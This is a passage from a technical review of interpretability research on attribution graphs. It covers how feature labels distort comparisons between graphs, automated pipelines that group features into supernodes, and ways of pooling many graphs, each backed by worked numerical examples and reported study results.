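To test how well labels describe a feature's effect on output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the feature while the model wrote text, then asked a judge which of three sets of text fitted the label. The other two sets came from amplifying random features. Labels based on outputs usually did better on this test, while labels based on inputs did better at predicting what activates the feature. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results overall. But even with the best labels for MLP-layer features, which are the closest to the transcoder features in attribution graphs, the judge picked the right set only 45 to 50 per cent of the time, against 33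 per cent for guessing.

Another weakness of the list of promoted tokens is that it covers only the feature's direct effect on the next token. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues found that the first-layer neuron contributing most to a prediction in Llama 3.1 8B was at an earlier token more than half the time. Such a neuron affects the output through attention heads, and the tokens it would promote at its own position may have little to do with that effect.

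A label can also be right in general but wrong for the feature's role on a particular prompt. One feature in the Dallas graph by Patel and colleagues is labeled "capital (economics)". The label is accurate, since the passages that activate the feature most strongly are about loans and capital markets, but the prompt is about capital cities. In the acronym graph, the "Digital" features mattered only for supplying the letter D, which no general label would have shown, however accurate. Patel and colleagues also found that their labels for arithmetic prompts were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had established.

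### Where labels enter a comparison

When two graphs use the same dictionary, index numbers identify their shared features. A wrong label therefore appears in both graphs and changes how the overlap is interpreted, but not the overlap itself. A researcher might correctly find that two graphs share a path of four features and then describe the wrong mechanism.

Labels affect the count once researchers compare supernodes instead of single features. If features are grouped by label, a "capital (economics)" feature might end up in the capital-city group in one graph but not in the other. Some labellers, including the one Patel and colleagues use, are also given the prompt, so the same feature can get different labels in different graphs.

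Features in different dictionaries or models have no shared index numbers, so researchers often treat two supernodes as the same if their labels match. Suppose each of two graphs has 10 supernodes, and 6 of them have a true counterpart in the other graph. The graphs then have 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 distinct supernodes between them, and their overlap (shared supernodes divided by distinct ones) is 6/14, or 0.43. Suppose also that each label is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, that two correct labels for the same role always match, and that wrong labels never match anything. A shared supernode is then recognised only if both of its labels are right, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time. On average, researchers would find 3.84 of the 6 shared supernodes and count 16.16 distinct ones instead of 14, giving a measured overlap of about 0.24.

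With $n$ supernodes in each graph, $s$ of them shared, and labels that are right with probability $p$, the measured overlap is roughly

$$\frac{p^2 s}{2n - p^2 s}.$$

Because $p$ is squared, even fairly accurate labels lose many matches:

| Labels that are right | Shared supernodes found, out of 6 | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 4.9 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 0.12 |

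A researcher whose labels are 80 per cent accurate could conclude that two models mostly work differently even though they actually share more than half of their steps. Patel and colleagues measured a score close to 80 per cent, but for choosing among ten labels. Two labellers who each describe a feature in their own words would probably agree less often.

Correct labels can also cause matching errors because of their wording. To check whether a graph contained a particular concept, Patel and colleagues had software search the labels for the concept's name or word stem. A search for "Portugal" missed "Portuguese", and the software wrongly matched "University of Budapest" to "University". They corrected such errors by hand, which is feasible for 100 prompts but not for many thousands.

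### How repeated mistakes create false matches

In the example, wrong labels never agree, so errors can only hide matches. But real labellers tend to repeat their mistakes. If one labels every feature about a place "location", a feature for cities in one model will appear to match a feature for rivers in another.

Suppose all 6 shared supernodes have correct labels, but 2 of the 4 unshared ones in each graph have vague labels that happen to agree. Comparing labels then gives 8 matches among 12 distinct supernodes, so the measured overlap is 0.67 instead of 0.43. Missed matches and false matches can also cancel out. With 2 of each, the measured overlap is still 0.43, but a third of the matches are wrong, and comparing the edges of those supernodes would mean comparing different mechanisms.

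Features often share a label even when experts write the labels. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent shared theirs with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features in 18 layers. The notes on some of these features show differences that the label omits, such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages". Most of the common labels are about grammar, so the percentage of features that share a label may be different for a whole dictionary.

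Features that share a label may all be labeled correctly. If a researcher wants to know whether two models both detect plural nouns, each of 101 features with that label is evidence that they do. The shared label is a problem if the researcher wants to know whether the models use that information in the same way, because one feature may help choose a verb while another does something unrelated.

Detection scores don't reveal such collisions, because they measure how well a label fits its own feature, not whether it fits another equally well. Two features can also each have an accurate label without the labels showing how the features are related. A researcher in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The researcher noticed this exception only after reading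 the two side by side.

Standardised wording reduces missed matches. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace free-text labels with a structured language, and report that the new labels are just as accurate and more consistent. With a fixed vocabulary, "Portugal" and "Portuguese" would be less likely to end up as different labels for one concept. But a smaller vocabulary forces more features to share each label, so a language that is too simple would produce fewer missed matches but more false ones.

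### Whether the errors can be reduced or corrected

Researchers can correct the count if errors are independent and their frequency is known. In the first example, dividing the 3.84 matches found by 0.64 gives the true 6. This correction fails when mistakes are repeated, because it assumes that every match is real. Researchers would then have to examine a random sample of both matched and unmatched pairs to estimate separately how often matches are false and how often real matches are missed.

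Using several labellers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three labellers were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time, and the measured overlap in the example would rise to 0.32. Kim and colleagues used labels from Llama, GPT and Gemini models, but warn that agreement between them may reflect shared biases. Seeing the description the labellers agree on can also influence the people who check it. One of their three researchers read this description before looking at the passages, and later had to reverse three judgements as a result. The two who looked at the passages first did not have this problem.

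Another option is to discard uncertain labels, but this can leave the overlap almost unchanged. Suppose researchers use a confidence score to remove the worst 30 per cent of labels. If those labels are right 45 per cent of the time and the rest are right 95 per cent of the time, overall accuracy before the removal is still 80 per cent. A shared supernode is now recognised only if both of its labels survive and both are right, which happens about 44 per cent of the time. The comparison finds 2.7 matches among the remaining labels, for an overlap of 0.23, almost the same as before. The matches are more trustworthy, but many of the remaining supernodes have lost their counterparts. This example also assumes that the confidence score identifies the worst labels, but most of the patternless features passed the score thresholds that Kim and colleagues tried.

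McCann proposes a score aimed at false matches. For each feature, software finds other features that are active on similar text, then collects passages that activate only one of the pair. The scorer has to use the label to tell these passages apart. If "plural nouns" fits both features, the scorer can only guess, and the score is about 0.5. McCann hasn't yet tested the method, which would take roughly 32 times as many queries as ordinary detection scoring.

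Researchers can match features without labels by running both models on the same texts and pairing the features that respond to the same passages. The experiments by Huang and colleagues support this approach, since measured activity was a much better guide than labels to which neurons affected the answer. Some features will have no match, because dictionaries can divide the same concept differently. The method can also pair two features that respond to the same text but promote different outputs.

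Matching features by their effects addresses that last problem. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched features have similar decoder vectors and how many have the same effect on the model's output. In DINOv2, an image model, more pairs passed this output test in layer 11 than in layer 6. It is still unknown whether two features that pass would also receive the same label. The test is also harder to apply between language models with different vocabularies, because their outputs need matching too.

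Labellers could also run experiments before settling on a description. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that proposes several competing labels, writes prompts that distinguish between them, and revises them based on the results. They report that this produces better labels than a single attempt. Such an experiment would quickly show that a feature labelled "Tom" activates on "Tom" only when "Hello" comes before it.

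None of these methods shows what a feature does on a particular prompt. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the feature while the model processes that prompt, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas features for California ones. If the matching supernode in another model passes the same test, the match no longer depends on how a labeller described either supernode. The test needs a suitable second prompt and a prediction about what should change, so it takes far more work than comparing labels. In a study of thousands of graphs, researchers could feasibly run it only on a sample of matches or on those a conclusion depends on.

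## Can software do the grouping that researchers do by hand?

Researchers have to form supernodes before they can match them between graphs. Supernodes are useful because dictionaries often divide one role among several features, but which features share a role depends on the prompt. The three "Digital" features in the acronym graph belong together only because completing that prompt depends on the word's first letter. If the task were to copy the title with its original capitalization, features for "DIGITAL" and "digital" would have different effects, and grouping them would hide a difference the task depends on.

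Ameisen and colleagues grouped features to suit the claim they were making. Features in a group might be active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group was more active on the word "synergy" than on the name, but they included it because it responded to both. No single measure of similarity would produce all of these groups, which helps explain why clustering by decoder vectors or by connections was not enough. The researchers did not measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge.

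Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, according to Patel and colleagues. At that rate, a person working 40 hours a week would need 25 to 50 weeks to annotate 1,000 graphs. Three pipelines described in 2026 are designed to automate this work, and each groups features using a different kind of evidence.

### Grouping by causes and effects

ADAG, which Arora and colleagues released in April 2026, traces the graph, groups its nodes and labels the groups. Its nodes are MLP neurons, though the method would also work with transcoder features. For each neuron on each prompt, it computes an attribution profile made of two lists:

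$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{logit}_j}{\partial m}.$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$th token in the prompt, and $\mathrm{logit}_j$ is the logit of the $j$th candidate for the next token. The first list shows how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second shows how much the neuron contributed to each candidate's logit. For example, the token "Dallas" might contribute most of the activation of a neuron in the Dallas graph, and that neuron might mainly raise the logit of "Austin".

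ADAG then measures how similar two neurons' input lists are, and does the same for their output lists. Both measures are cosine similarities, with negative values set to zero. If $A_c$ and $B_c$ are the two results on prompt $c$, the overall similarity of the neurons is

$$S = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{2A_cB_c}{A_c + B_c},$$

where $C$ contains the prompts on which both neurons survive pruning. This type of average, the harmonic mean, is high only if both values are high. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions score zero.

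Finally, spectral clustering divides the neurons into groups with high similarity inside each group and low similarity between groups. With 64 groups on questions about state capitals, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the candidates, compared with 10.3 per cent for a standard clustering method applied directly to the profiles. But the groups were not sharply separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more compact, distinct clusters. Another version of the method scored 0.27, but Arora and colleagues preferred the first because the other produced much more uneven groups and mixed more opposing neurons.

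To label a group, ADAG averages its members' profiles and gives the averages to a language model, which writes several descriptions of the inputs and of the outputs. ADAG keeps the descriptions with the best simulation scores, and another model shortens them into a label. Arora and colleagues compared such descriptions with a human expert's on groups that people had formed by hand, so they tested the labelling and not the clustering. The average scores also hide large differences. For the "say Austin" group, the expert's description of the inputs scored 0.67 and the automatic one 0.44.

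Arora and colleagues tested the clusters by setting their neurons to zero. On the Dallas question, Llama 3.1 8B normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Removing the cluster "capital city first token" this way made "Texas" the top answer, with 93.4 per cent. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster instead lowered "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1. Both results fit the labels. Of the 25 clusters they tested on this prompt, 22 changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points, so the two large effects depended on which cluster was removed.

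ADAG forms its clusters once for the whole set of questions, so the same cluster can also be tested on other prompts. Removing the "capital city first token" cluster on a question about California changed the top answer from "Sacramento" to "California". In another experiment, Arora and colleagues found clusters that affected how often the model gave harmful medical advice.

The labels are less dependable than the clusters. The paper's appendix labels the capital-city clusters twice, and cluster 8 is first "not[factual city answers]" and then "not[Phoenix Arizona]". In the larger Qwen3 32B, removing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 per cent to 1 per cent, although the label sounds irrelevant to Dallas. Anyone searching many graphs by label for a "capitals" step could miss this one.

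### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler approach, which is to let a language model sort feature descriptions. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and per-layer transcoders, and used GPT-5 mini both to describe the features and to group them. The grouping has three phases:

1. The model reads descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the likeliest next tokens, and proposes named groups.
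2. It reads the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to a group or leaves it ungrouped.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups that seem irrelevant.

The grouping follows detailed instructions. Features that promote a concept must stay separate from features that represent it, so "say Texas" and "Texas" can't merge. Features about grammar usually stay ungrouped. Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents if it has 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents if it has about 585. This low cost let Patel and colleagues annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences.

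The results were compared with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language-model judge read a description of a supernode (a group of features) and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In a second test, the judge had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated members of the group.

| Groups | Correct feature found | Correct passages found |
|---|---|---|
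| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Made by the pipeline, 50 features shown | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Made by the pipeline, all features shown | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The fairest comparison is with the version given 50 features, because its groups were closest in size to the human ones. The full version probably had an easier test. The wrong options came from the graph's ungrouped features, which are mostly irrelevant once the pipeline has grouped every relevant one.

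Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. For 97 of them, the pipeline produced a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the pipeline had not grouped them, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. GPT-5 mini can itself answer that Dallas is in Texas, so it might name a group "Texas" even if the feature descriptions don't support that name. It is instructed to take names only from the descriptions, but the interventions are stronger evidence against this problem, since suppressing the intermediate groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling their activity raised it.

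The pipeline did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier work had found that models add numbers along parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 addition problems and obtained 1,885 supernodes. Only 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the rest were named for symbols in the prompt, such as "plus signs", or for outputting some number.

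ADAG gave a clearer picture of addition, but its labels helped little. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers below 100 and plotted where each cluster was active. One cluster in the graph for 18 + 24 was active mainly when the sum was near 40 or 140, a pattern no one could have seen in a single graph. Four different clusters in that graph had the label "not[correct sums]". Removing or doubling any one cluster never changed the model's answer, 42, as one would expect if many partial methods contribute to it.

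### Grouping by response to test sentences

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by how they activate on a few new sentences. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes roughly five short probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software records where each feature is most active in each probe and summarises the results as a cross-prompt activation signature.

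One feature in layer 20 shows why the extra sentences help. From the Dallas prompt alone, it might seem to detect the word "is", where it is most active. In the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", in positions where the next word is "capital", so the software names it "Say (capital)".

Fixed rules turn each signature into one of four roles:

- A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80 per cent of the probes, and on no other word, detects that word.
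- A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks mainly on function words such as "is" promotes a nearby content word.
- A feature whose activity is spread across the sentence represents a relationship.
- Most remaining features represent a broader concept.

Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. For the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, whereas a published human annotation grouped about 20 into five.

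Birardi and Paulo then tested whether they could replace one answer with another by intervening on the groups. For example, they tried to make the Oakland prompt produce "Austin" by suppressing the groups for Oakland, California and Sacramento and amplifying the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random features from the same layers but outside the relevant groups.

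| Task | Pairs | Success with supernodes | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The supernode result for each pair is the best of several attempts. The software tried seven combinations of groups (the city alone, the city and state, and so on) and searched for a suitable strength. With all three groups at the standard strength, only 31.4 per cent of the state pairs worked. The search for the random sets also covered different strengths, but not the seven combinations.

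A smaller experiment suggests that the extra attempts don't explain the difference. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point, features grouped by hand produced "Austin" for 38 states. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the names of those groups but still tried all seven combinations, they didn't get "Austin" for any state. The automatic groups produced it for 40 states, but each attempt amplified an average of 96.5 features, compared with 4 for the human groups. Many of the features the software added may therefore be unnecessary.

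The random sets also show that removing a correct answer is weak evidence that a group is meaningful. In the state task, they removed the original answer 83 per cent of the time, almost as often as the supernodes did (93 per cent). In the other three tasks, they removed it more often. Replacing "Austin" with a particular alternative, as ADAG's capital-city cluster did, is much harder to achieve by accident.

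### Three meanings of "the same role"

The three pipelines would probably all group the "Digital" features, but for different reasons, and on other features they can disagree.

| Pipeline | Two features have the same role if | What stays ungrouped |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | They depend on the same prompt tokens and affect the same candidate answers | Nothing that survives pruning |
| Patel and colleagues | A language model judges that their descriptions fit one concept relevant to the prompt | Grammatical and weakly related features |
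| Birardi and Paulo | They show the same pattern of activity in test sentences and get the same name | Features with an inconsistent role or name |

Neurons for Dallas and neurons for Texas both depend on the token "Dallas" and both support "Austin", so ADAG can easily put them in the same cluster. Of the 25 clusters in that graph, only "Dallas Texas" had a name that mentioned Texas or Austin. The step from the city to the state, which made this example well known, is therefore hard to see in ADAG's version. The other two pipelines separate Dallas from Texas because the features have different descriptions and activate most strongly on different words.

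The methods would also group the feature labelled "capital (economics)" differently. If it helps the model name a capital city, ADAG would tend to group it with the other "capital" neurons, and so would probe prompting if the feature's activation peaks on the word "capital". Patel and colleagues instruct their model to keep such alternative meanings apart. Ameisen and colleagues would probably have included it, as they did the "synergy" feature.

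### Whether a judge's approval makes a group real

High scores from a language-model judge show that the features in a group have similar descriptions, not that the model uses them as a unit. The arithmetic groups that Patel and colleagues found uninformative still did well on their tests, scoring 87 per cent on finding the correct feature and 70 per cent on finding the correct passages. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure a group's internal coherence and not whether the grouping reveals meaningful structure.

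The test also favours their method. Their pipeline sorts features by description, and the judge then checks whether the descriptions fit together. A person may instead group two features because they feed the same later node, even if they respond to different kinds of text. Such a group could be right about the mechanism and still get a low score, so the score of 66.6 per cent for the human groups isn't good evidence that they were worse. Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with judges from two other companies and got a similar ranking on finding features. That ranking is therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of one judge, but all the judges were given the same kind of description.

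Interventions come closer to testing whether a group of features is real, but they rarely show exactly which features it should include. The human and automatic groups for Dallas worked about equally well, although one used about 24 times as many features per attempt as the other. Neither result distinguishes the features that belong in the group from those that merely do no harm. A stricter test would remove features one at a time, or compare the group with slightly larger and smaller versions.

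### What people still decide

People still choose how finely to divide the graph. Arora and colleagues set the number of clusters by hand, at 64 for capitals, 20 for medical advice and 256 for addition. Birardi and Paulo chose four roles, but standard clustering methods applied to their signatures pointed to between 8 and 13 clusters. Their rules for assigning roles were fairly stable, since moving any of the main thresholds by 10 per cent changed the role of at most 1.5 per cent of features.

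Researchers make other decisions when they write the prompts and instructions. Probe prompting relies on a list of 87 English function words, and it gave incoherent results on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French ones. In an earlier version of the method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, people also vetted the list of concepts. The rules that Patel and colleagues wrote for GPT-5 mini determine whether neighbouring states form one group or several. For an analogy about countries and languages, their pipeline put countries, nationalities and languages in separate groups, while the human annotation used broader ones. Comparing the two versions would therefore suggest differences that come only from the annotators.

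Even with fixed rules, the same feature can end up under different names. The Dallas and Oakland graphs that Birardi and Paulo compared share 148 features, of which 119 are in the same supernode in both. Another 15 belong to "Say (Austin)" in one graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other. Both names may be right for their prompts. But software that matched the graphs by supernode name would miss these 15 features, while matching by index number would find them.

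ADAG avoids this problem within one set of prompts by running one clustering across all of them. But if researchers add prompts and rerun the clustering, the average similarities change and the groups may change too. To add graphs later without redefining the old supernodes, researchers would have to freeze the existing groups and decide how to assign neurons that had not appeared before.

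## How are many graphs combined, and what has that shown?

Now that software can label and group features, researchers can practically analyse hundreds or thousands of attribution graphs together. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues describe single graphs as "execution traces", because each records how the model handled one input, not the general algorithm it follows. They suggest merging graphs from several prompts to recover that algorithm. Researchers can merge graphs in several ways, and their findings depend largely on which one they choose.

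### Six ways to combine three graphs

Take three prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one each for Dallas, Oakland and Miami. Suppose all three graphs use the same dictionary and, unlike real graphs, contain only five features each. The Dallas graph has four edges:

- "Dallas" → "Texas", with a value of 4
- "Texas" → "say Austin", 3
- "capital" → "say a capital", 5
- "say a capital" → "say Austin", 2

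The other two graphs have the same shape and the same values, but with Oakland, California and Sacramento, or Miami, Florida and Tallahassee.

| Method | What researchers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Keep everything that appears in any graph | 11 features and 10 edges, including every city and state |
| Intersection | Keep only what appears in all graphs | "capital" → "say a capital" |
| Frequency count | Count how many graphs contain each feature | "capital" and "say a capital" in 3 of 3, the other nine features in 1 of 3 |
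| Averaged edges | Average each edge over all graphs, using 0 where it is absent | "capital" → "say a capital" stays at 5, but "Dallas" → "Texas" falls from 4 to 1.3 |
| Clustering by role | Group features that do the same job, then compare the groups | City → state → that state's capital, in all three |
| Summary statistics | Describe each graph by numbers such as its size | 5 features and 4 edges each |

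The intersection loses the state, although the step from city to state makes this example interesting. What remains would fit any prompt that asks for a capital. The union keeps the states, but it is a list of separate facts. With one prompt for each of the 50 states, it would have 152 features. Averaging over the same 50 graphs would reduce the "Dallas" → "Texas" edge to 0.08. Researchers could instead average each edge only over the graphs that contain it, but then an edge that appeared once by accident could look as strong as one that appeared 50 times.

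Only clustering by role gives the general description "find the state, then its capital". That description depends partly on the decision to treat "Texas", "California" and "Florida" as having the same role. The merged graph would look the same if the model had memorised a separate route for every city. Interventions can help distinguish a general mechanism from memorised routes. In the earlier experiment, swapping Texas features for California ones produced "Sacramento", which suggests that the later steps use whatever state is active, as the general description implies.

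Summary statistics don't record what the features represent, and a question about the currency of the country containing Paris might produce a graph with exactly the same shape as a question on another subject. But it also means researchers can compare these numbers between dictionaries, or even between models, without matching any features.

### Which graphs belong together?

If half the prompts use one mechanism and half use another, an averaged graph describes neither, so researchers sometimes cluster the prompts before combining their graphs.

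*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) combines traces through the attention heads and MLP layers, one for each prompt, for the indirect-object task. The traces form several distinct families instead of one universal circuit. In Gemma, prompts tend to cluster by which name comes first, though some clusters contain both orders. Sorting the prompts by template would therefore still mix different circuits.

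Clustering can also recover tasks without using their labels. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* mixes prompts from four tasks and clusters them. On all three models tested, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Some clusters covered only part of a task. For example, GPT-2's two-person and three-person indirect-object prompts fell into separate clusters. Other clusters combined several versions of a task, so the right level of grouping depends on the model as well as the task.

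### Connections that hold on every prompt

Researchers would have less need to pool graphs if they could read general connections directly from the weights. The part of an edge's weight that is the same on every prompt is known as a virtual weight. Its formula is the earlier one for edges, with the routes through attention heads left out:

$$V_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} W_{enc,t}.$$

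In principle, a complete table of virtual weights would be a wiring diagram for the transcoder's features, apart from connections through attention heads.

Many virtual weights are misleading. The model has far more features than dimensions to represent them in, so features share dimensions and almost every pair has some virtual weight. Two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight that has no effect. Interference refers to connections that exist only because of this sharing of dimensions and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

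One remedy is to take into account how often features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted version (TWERA) do this with averages, written $\mathbb{E}$, over a large body of text:

$$\mathrm{ERA} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\right] V_{s\to t}, \qquad \mathrm{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{s\to t}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore an averaged edge, limited to the route along the residual stream.

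Suppose the feature "say Austin" has a virtual weight of 0.5 from "Texas" and 2 from "ballet". In 1,000 tokens of text, "say Austin" is active 20 times. On ten of these tokens, its activation is 5 and that of "Texas" is 4. On the other ten, its activation is 1 and "Texas" is inactive. "Ballet" is never active when "say Austin" is, so its ERA and TWERA are 0, although its virtual weight is four times as large as that of "Texas". For "Texas", ERA is 0.5 × (10 × 4)/1,000 = 0.02. TWERA is 0.5 × 200/60 = 1.67, which estimates how much "Texas" contributes when "say Austin" is active. A plain average over the 20 tokens would be 1. TWERA is higher because it gives less weight to tokens where "say Austin" is weakly active, and weak activations often have mixed meanings.

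If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so both measures are zero however important the suppression is. TWERA can also be high for a pair with a tiny virtual weight merely because the two features are often active together.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters to find out how much of a model's wiring is interference. They fitted a transcoder to its MLP and wrote out all of the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. They scored each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities. For samples of the weights, they also measured helpfulness, which is how much worse the model's predictions get without the weight.

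One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats (a unit of information), and removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. But nearly half of a random sample of 7,765 weights were helpful on average, so a complete description of a single layer would still need tens of millions of connections. Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that removing interference won't make the model readable unless researchers also find better units. They regard ERA and TWERA as rough measures of effectiveness. At moderate levels of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights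 were mixed together, so even an edge with a substantial average may not be useful.

The original reason for making a separate graph for each prompt was to avoid interference, since each graph includes only active features. Pooling those graphs is a way to get back to general connections without starting from every possible pair of features.

### Recurring features, tested on new prompts

Frequency counts work best when the prompts have a lot in common. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that keep notes between conversations. The agent's software makes separate calls to a language model to extract facts (Write), to decide whether to add, update, delete or ignore a fact (Manage), and to answer questions from the stored facts (Read).

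They traced 200 graphs for each task in each of six models, using only cases the model had handled correctly. They counted which features recurred and reduced each collection to between 50 and 200 features. On the held-out 30 per cent of prompts, they set the ten most recurrent features to zero and measured the change in the probability of the model's answer. For comparison, they did the same with random active features from the same layers. The table gives the difference between the two effects for the Qwen 3 models.

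| Parameters | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the smallest model, only the Manage features had a detectable effect. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3 and concluded that small models can decide what to do with a memory before they can reliably extract or use its content. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Write and Read share a group of about ten late-layer features. This group appeared in 45 of the 60 held-out Write graphs.

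The result is close to a mechanism claim because it specifies features and their order, and predicts the effect of removing them on new prompts. But its scope is narrower than "agent memory", because each job had its own fixed prompt template, and any feature that responds to the template will recur in every graph for that job. In the smallest model, the recurrent Read features were active only on formatting tokens. The results partly differed in a second memory system with different prompts, where the smallest model's Write features also had a detectable effect.

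The results also depend on the cutoff of ten features. When Mao and colleagues removed 100 features instead, the Write effect in the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.224 to 0.358, while in the 4-billion-parameter model it hardly changed. The larger model's circuit seems to be spread over more features, so a fixed cutoff makes it look weaker than it is.

Random features are also a fairly easy baseline to beat. A feature could recur in every graph for a task, and matter for that task, because almost everything the model does depends on it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a harder test, comparing the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing the circuits of five other tasks. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, the difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers scored importance. For circuits made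 of neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points, and circuits made of features were about as task-specific. Pooling graphs of features or neurons can therefore reveal something about a particular task that pooling coarser circuits may not.

### Patterns in the shape of graphs

Graphs might also reveal when a model is making a mistake, even if nobody interprets their features. To test this, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems step by step and computed an attribution graph for each step. They reduced each graph to a list of numbers, including how many features remained after pruning, how active and influential they were, how many were in each layer, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step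 was wrong.

The problems were artificial arithmetic, artificial true-or-false logic, and GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. A program checked the artificial problems. A larger language model judged the GSM8K steps, and people reviewed a substantial share of them. The scores below are the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50.

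| Test problems | Best other method | Trained on the same kind | Trained on one other kind | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 55.1 or 69.6 | 90.5 |
| Logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 45.8 or 61.6 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 70.2 | 44.4 or 57.0 | 70.6 |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its internal activity. The graph classifier beat them all when the training and test problems were of the same kind. When it was trained on one kind and tested on another, it beat the best other method in only one of six cases and did worse than guessing in two. A single classifier could learn the warning signs for all three kinds, but it needed training examples of each.

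Even on arithmetic, where it did best, the classifier would have to flag 37 per cent of the correct steps to catch 95 per cent of the errors. On logic and GSM8K, it would have to flag about 80 per cent of the correct steps.

It is also unclear how much the pattern of connections contributes. On arithmetic, removing all measures of that pattern lowered the score only from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the measures of the features' activity and influence lowered it to 88.3. Another group of measures includes the probability of the output, which researchers can obtain without a graph.

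Zhao and colleagues found more direct evidence about one error. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and a last-layer feature associated with multiplication was very active in the graph. When they set this feature to zero, the model added the 7 first and got the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by amplifying a feature. These are claims about the mechanisms behind two individual mistakes, whereas the pooled result is a separate statistical regularity for each kind of problem.

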